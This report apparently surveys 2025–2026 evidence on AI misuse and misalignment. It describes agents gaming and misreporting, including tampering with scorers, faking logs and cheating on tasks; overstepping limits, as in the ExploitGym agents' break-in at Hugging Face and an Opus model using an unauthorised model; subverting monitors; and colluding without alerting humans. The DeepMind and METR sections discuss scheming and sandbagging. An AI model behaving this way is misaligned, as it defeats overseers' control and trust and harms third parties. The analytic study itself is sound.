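A capability threshold is only useful if the ability it measures makes a real harm more likely, and a pathway model also requires an estimate of how much more likely. Test scores can't settle this because they leave out the person using the AI and the obstacles between that person and the harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether it could help a beginner in a laboratory.

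### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic said that a laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, but didn't name the trial. The best match is the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe as the largest of its kind. That trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded.

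The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

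The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate were 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled a small success rate.

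The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the estimate is better treated as a reason to run a bigger trial than as a finding.

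The trial tests a threat model based on a generic capability, in which an AI that is good at biology makes novices dangerous. The trial covers only part of any pathway to harm, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts, whom the companies' biological thresholds treat separately. Experts might gain more than novices from the same model because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, but they also need less help to begin with. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts, and the trial's co-author at METR expects one to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*,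 a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers in ordinary science use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Wrong advice and newer models

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If hands-on skill were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference.

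*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses a planning step that required only a computer, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to try an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

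The models had often given wrong advice. The reanalysis can't show how many of the people with bad plans would have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Wrong advice becomes a weaker barrier as models improve, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

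This strengthens the objection that the trial was out of date when it ended. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models were at least six months old. Anthropic made the same complaint about such studies in general.

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task needed no laboratory skill, so the 1.8-fold speed-up can't be assumed to apply to biology.

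The co-author proposes running a large trial perhaps every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, similar to some biology benchmarks, but took four people more than a year. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

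No larger public laboratory trial seems to have followed, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding needn't conflict with the 2025 trial, since someone can have a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. The second is harder to reconcile with the trial, and would deserve more weight if AISI published the comparison in full.

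A large effect in the laboratory might raise the risk of an outbreak by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI, if a repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, and the forecasters as a group had overestimated the trial's success rates. But it is one of the few published attempts to connect a laboratory result to a harm, and it implies that a company can't infer the size of a danger directly from the size of an uplift.

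### A similar trial for hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly larger and later trial at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most of the measured effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

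On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first few questions. AI seems to have given them enough knowledge or confidence to get started, but helped them much less with finishing. Roughly the same thing happened in the biology laboratory.

The two trials treated safeguards differently. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial is therefore a fair test of what a casual misuser would gain from a public chatbot. It probably underestimates the gain for someone who can get around the refusals, which is the kind of attacker the quantitative cyber models assume.

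### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. The company attributed the operation to the Chinese state with high confidence. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group bypassed the model's safeguards and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". If that means about five, the group broke into roughly one in six of its targets.

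Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that the job would have needed about ten people without the AI. The two figures are consistent, since 10–20% of the work of ten people is the work of one or two.

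But the percentage covers only work during the attacks. People first had to build the system that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

The campaign is better evidence that AI lets each attacker attempt more intrusions than that it makes any one attempt more likely to succeed. AI did most of the work, but a skilled group without it might also have got into a handful of 30 organisations, and Anthropic had no such group for comparison.

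Outsiders also questioned the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognise the same attackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations therefore couldn't check whether they had been victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company with disclosing the campaign but said the public still didn't know which tasks AI had actually speeded up. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested they wanted attention.

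Anthropic first wrote in its public summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Most of these objections concern how much the AI contributed, and few critics doubted that the campaign took place. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the 80–90% figure, so it shouldn't be used as a measurement in a risk model. Still, a hostile group got a commercial model to do a large part of real intrusions, some of which succeeded. This is stronger evidence for a concrete pathway than any trial with volunteers, because the attackers and targets were real. It doesn't show how often the pathway succeeds, because Anthropic can see only the use of its own models and one campaign isn't enough to estimate a rate. It also isn't evidence about misalignment, because people chose the targets and the goal.

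### Later cases and the difficulty of counting them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving suspected state groups, criminals and spyware companies. One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop summarises the report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

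That is hard to reconcile with the RAND trial, in which novices with AI almost never completed the harder attacks. Newer models may explain some of the difference, since the trial used models from 2025. Selection probably explains some of it too, because a trial includes everyone who fails, whereas Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. A few lone criminals could now be working at the level of a state group while most beginners still fail.

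Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from the rest. This is a useful correction to threat models that classify attackers only by their expertise. But the number of bans depends on how hard Anthropic looks as well as on how many people misuse its models, and the sample excludes anyone who escaped detection or used another company's model.

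Only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it was illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs to copy their abilities). Better safeguards and restricted access could explain why there were no others, but so could a lack of interest among criminals. Judgements about the danger of these models therefore still rest mostly on tests.

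### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it thought the model's hacking ability was too dangerous for general use. Sceptics suspected that this ability was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found that the answer differed between the two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in software and then exploiting it.

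Mythos Preview brought a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend had continued, other models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, so restricting access to it could give defenders a head start of months but not years.

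Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may be due to funding, because Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. One startup reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

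The software library curl allows a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools, because its developers had reportedly already searched it with some of them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl is unusually well audited, so this result may be a poor guide to ordinary software. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves people time. A clean test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

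The review is evidence about a generic capability. It supports treating Mythos Preview as a step up when applying a capability threshold, but it can't show how many more attacks would succeed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's later tests of Astra on a protected browser and operating system came closer to answering that question, though a company's live network also has staff who may notice an intrusion.

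The surge in recorded flaws is also partly good news, because defenders found them and can repair them. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The same model could therefore do a lot of damage or very little, depending on how quickly people install updates.

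## Assessments of deception and autonomy inside AI companies

A model used inside the company that built it could cause harm that nobody asked for, whereas in the espionage campaign and the laboratory trials, people chose the goal and AI helped them pursue it. METR and Google DeepMind both assessed this danger by starting with generic capabilities, mainly deception and the ability to work without supervision. METR found that agents could plausibly start operating without permission but couldn't withstand a determined effort to stop them. Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

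### METR's access to four companies

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to the most capable models it was then using internally and to their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also told METR privately what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, then wrote the public report and released it in May.

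METR assessed companies, whereas most published tests assess a single model around the time of its release. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explains that tests of a model alone leave out opportunity, which depends on how well the company has secured its own computers. A company may also make heavy use of a model it isn't selling, and Wiblin says that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU don't cover a model until it goes on sale.

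METR considered the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is more specific than "loss of control", but it leaves open what the agents would do next. They might sabotage research, steal something or just finish a task with computing power that nobody had given them. METR didn't have to choose between these scenarios, because it only had to judge whether agents could reach a stage that many such scenarios share.

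### Means, motive and opportunity

METR based its judgement on six key facts, sorted into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings in much the same way.

As for means, agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding a program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made no money in any of four runs.

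A secret operation depends heavily on the skills that agents lacked. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its defences. He collected 32 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the models would probably have done worse if they had needed to devise the strategies themselves.

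On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR relied mainly on real behaviour, including publicly reported incidents, incidents companies described to it privately, and cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Companies report much lower rates because cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible.

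METR was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. Its evidence on motive therefore mostly supports the proxy argument, in which training strengthens whatever scores well, and gives less support to the idea that capable systems seek power in general. However, an agent pursuing a good score may still seek more resources. In one case, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model, but its account for that model had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free model and used that instead. Wiblin thinks such limits on computing power are the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment.

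METR's most reassuring finding about opportunity was that the best models still had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their plans. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, which could have made it read well but no longer reflect how the model reached its decision.

The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. Rein, acting as a misaligned model, could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but nobody was monitoring his notes and brainstorming. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had seen that material, and it concluded that the same task would be very hard for current models, which have to plan in writing. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as he finds them. An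 Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise, and no other company had yet invited an outside tester to do the same, so the results are not evidence that Anthropic was worse protected than the others.

### Small rogue deployments and METR's forecast

METR concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. According to 80,000 Hours, a small deployment might have enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude would get caught within days, or weeks at most, and that the company could reverse most of what it had done.

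80,000 Hours says that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run such deployments in pursuit of their own goals. METR's claim is weaker because it includes the word "plausibly", and the motive it documented was mostly to complete a task.

Staying hidden is hard because an agent has to get many things right. Suppose an operation takes 20 independent steps and the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding detection at each one. Its chance of avoiding detection throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, the overall chance rises to about 82%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make the whole operation much more likely to stay hidden, and agents that looked harmless in one assessment may not look harmless in the next.

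METR forecast that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially "in the coming months" because capabilities were advancing so quickly. The forecast specifies a kind of behaviour, a setting and a rough date, which is more than most abstract arguments do. It doesn't put a number on "substantially", but METR had described robustness by what a deployment could survive, so anyone who repeats the exercise can compare the results. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face provided an unplanned test in July.

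Robustness is also only one measure of danger. It matters a great deal for a takeover or for slow sabotage of later models, because both take time, but it matters less for quick harm. Agents that run for a single day could still damage another organisation, and the company that built them can't undo that damage the way it could undo a change to its own code.

### What the companies could withhold

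METR is unusually open about the limits of the pilot. A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of any of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could also have private information removed or anonymised, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says no other redactions were that important, though some removed interesting examples.

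The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR also wanted to stay on good terms with them, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

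METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. Companies have more reason to remove signs of danger than signs of safety, so the limits are more likely to have made the report too reassuring than too alarming. METR's finding that agents could start a rogue deployment is therefore easier to trust than its finding that they couldn't make one robust.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind drew a stronger conclusion from a shorter list of abilities. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues there published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its argument roughly as follows:

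1. To cause severe harm in a given deployment, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm in that deployment, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, and stealth means its ability to get around basic oversight. The argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't require proving that a model is aligned, which is much harder than testing what it can do.

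DeepMind analysed sabotage of code, research and people's decisions to show that these threats require both stealth and situational awareness. It also built tests to show that a model lacks these abilities. In one stealth test, a model works in customer support, where breaking the rules saves time but is penalised if an occasional check detects it. In one situational awareness test, the model's settings prevent it from writing an answer as long as the task requires, and it has to notice this and change them.

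Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the same argument to a later model. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, so Google judged that it had not reached the threshold for misalignment. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the threshold. The commentary criticizes Google for giving no details. Inconsistency is more reassuring for stealth than for most abilities, because a failed attempt at concealment may alert people.

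Google applied the same argument to outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". It accepted that this might affect some users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. If severe harm doesn't require those two abilities, Google should have given the finding more weight.

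A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose to hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Google looked for sandbagging and found none, but in some transcripts Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. A low score on the awareness tests therefore means that a model seldom used what it knew about its surroundings, and the model may still be able to tell that it is in a test.

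### The external review

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that draws on established safety engineering. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people who write safety cases. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one or meant it purely as research. That is a harsh test for a research paper, but it was reasonable here because Google's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case.

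Barrett and colleagues first had trouble finding out what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google-wide use would bring a model much closer to products such as Search, Android and Chrome, where a mistake could affect billions of people.

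The reviewers then did their own pathway analysis, looking for ways a model could cause severe harm directly and ways the company's defences could weaken first, leaving a later model freer to do damage. Some of these pathways don't require scheming. Even if a model is well-intentioned, staff may gradually lose the understanding they would need to notice that something has gone wrong as they hand more work to AI. The reviewers concluded that "mundane unreliability rather than misalignment could cause severe harm".

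They supported this with two historical accidents:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost it more than $460 million.

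Nobody involved in either accident needed exceptional stealth. All it took was access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks.

These examples are limited evidence. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both cases were accidents, which don't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. But CrowdStrike does count against DeepMind's argument that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth. In that case, ordinary oversight failed to stop people who weren't trying to avoid it. The example also counts against the safety case's broadest claim, that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm in the deployment.

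Barrett and colleagues found little other support for the claim that both abilities are necessary. DeepMind cited two earlier works as support for needing situational awareness, but Barrett and colleagues thought these showed only that it comes in degrees and matters for safety. They described the comparison with human employees as an intuitive analogy. AI systems can work faster and in greater numbers than human employees, their errors can be more correlated, and they may produce more output than people can check.

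They were somewhat less critical of the tests, judging the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The tests examined the model largely by itself. In practice it would also have memory, tools and instructions, which can supply information about its surroundings that it would otherwise have to work out.

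Perhaps the most important objection, that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, appears only in the notes from the reviewers' first reading. The safety case was supposed to rest on what the model can't do, but it also depends on how well people are watching. This matters in practice because METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality, although it published too little about Google in particular to settle whether monitoring there was effective.

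The argument will also hold only for a limited time. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors over about four months. But developers are trying to build many of the skills that underlie stealth and situational awareness, such as planning and understanding what other people believe, because those skills make products more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer applied.

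DeepMind's part in the review was small. It clarified the intended main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised it for publishing the argument and its tests, and said the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

### Relying on a short list of abilities

Reasoning from generic capabilities can cover many pathways with a single result, without describing each one. If every kind of deliberate sabotage requires concealment, an AI model that can't conceal anything can't carry out any of them, including those nobody has thought of, whereas the cyber risk model needed separate estimates for each of nine scenarios. Developers can also test the capabilities before any harm occurs and repeat the tests on each new AI model.

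But this only works if the abilities are necessary for every pathway. Suppose that testing leaves a 1% chance that a model has both abilities, and that there is a 3% chance of severe harm by pathways that don't require both. The total risk could then be as high as 4%. Better tests of stealth might reduce the 1% almost to zero, but they would not reduce the 3%, and only an analysis of the pathways could reveal that it existed.

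*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The inability argument never established that every pathway needs both abilities, which was surprising because safety engineers normally list the hazards and pathways first and then argue that they have dealt with each one. The paper considers a larger safety case, RobotCorp, that fixes this by breaking the risk down by pathway and adding controls. The inability argument can then cover the pathways that require scheming, while other safeguards deal with the rest.

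METR's conclusion is narrower, so this problem affects it less. METR argued only that agents lacked the skill to make a rogue deployment robust, not that they couldn't cause severe harm. It also examined motive and opportunity separately, so it could report that agents often cheat and that monitoring has gaps, even though the agents' lack of skill limited the immediate danger.

In April 2026, ten days before the date on the external review, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moved the two abilities from its critical levels to a new lower tier, for risks of significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches this tier, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. Google may consider the model's propensities and the company's defences as well as the model's abilities. But the framework requires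 a safety case only at the critical levels, and it still treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the necessary capabilities.

By October, Google was assessing more than those levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks and a separate assessment of alignment, which covers cheating and overreach. METR had found that agents routinely did both on hard tasks, and neither necessarily requires much stealth.

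## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In early 2026, METR found that agents inside AI companies often cheated on hard tasks. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cheated together for days and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the process. Outside investigators then read much of the agents' reasoning, which lets people compare the incident with earlier threat models in unusual detail.

### What happened

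OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access to reach the flag.

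The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for it. Other agents discovered they could leave notes too, and by late May some had also reached the internet from tasks that were supposed to be offline. In early July their activity overloaded the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and on 7 July the company restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation.

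On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a new request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and they had found and confirmed a way to work out the flag for any ExploitGym task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the published paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check this, so they spent the following days trying to fool it.

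Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of three projects: replacing the impossible programs with solvable ones, tampering with the scoring, and falsifying the record of their own actions. Some of them were searching for information about the scorer when they turned to Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working login details for the site, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on it. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons nobody has explained publicly, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

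Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. By then other agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff found the agents after a security alert on 19 July, and by the next day the staff had connected them to the Hugging Face break-in.

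### Six days of investigation

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

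OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say the report notes every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

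Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had also locked away the main model, so nobody could rerun the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still misbehaved.

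The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained actions that agents had faked, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

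Cotra said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that the transcripts the investigators had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. The large joint projects became clear only on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a fuller set, so a shorter inquiry would have missed them. The figures for agents and messages are fairly solid because the investigators checked them against the board itself. Their findings about motive depend much more on the judgement of an AI reader.

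### Learning how the test was scored

The agents in the break-in could already produce the answers, and most of them were looking for information about the scorer. Early accounts instead described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. One was by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), written on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

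| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. The categories also overlap, because an agent might want an old transcript to see how the scorer had treated it.

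OpenAI instead emphasizes looking up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. But it agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the grader. The agents' reasons for attacking affect what a company should fix. Better protection for the answers would help against agents that steal them, but would have done little about agents that had already worked out the answers and were trying to make them look legitimate.

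The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did.

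If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the probability that all would stay silent would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. So either the chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. Correlation is likely, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar instructions. A company therefore can't assume that a large group of agents will include an informer, as a large group of people might.

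### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident:

- **Reward hacking.** Complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and training sometimes rewarded them. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it but had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward.
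- **Persistence on tasks that seem impossible.** Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger budgets for reasoning were also more likely to end up there.
- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool. It believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels, and found that the more serious cases increased during training.
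- **Adopting goals from one another.** One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

This is good evidence that the behaviour came partly from training. It is weaker evidence about how much each of the four patterns mattered, because OpenAI looked for them with monitors it had tuned to the incident. Cotra points out that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face in this way before. The agents combined habits that training had strengthened with a general ability to plan.

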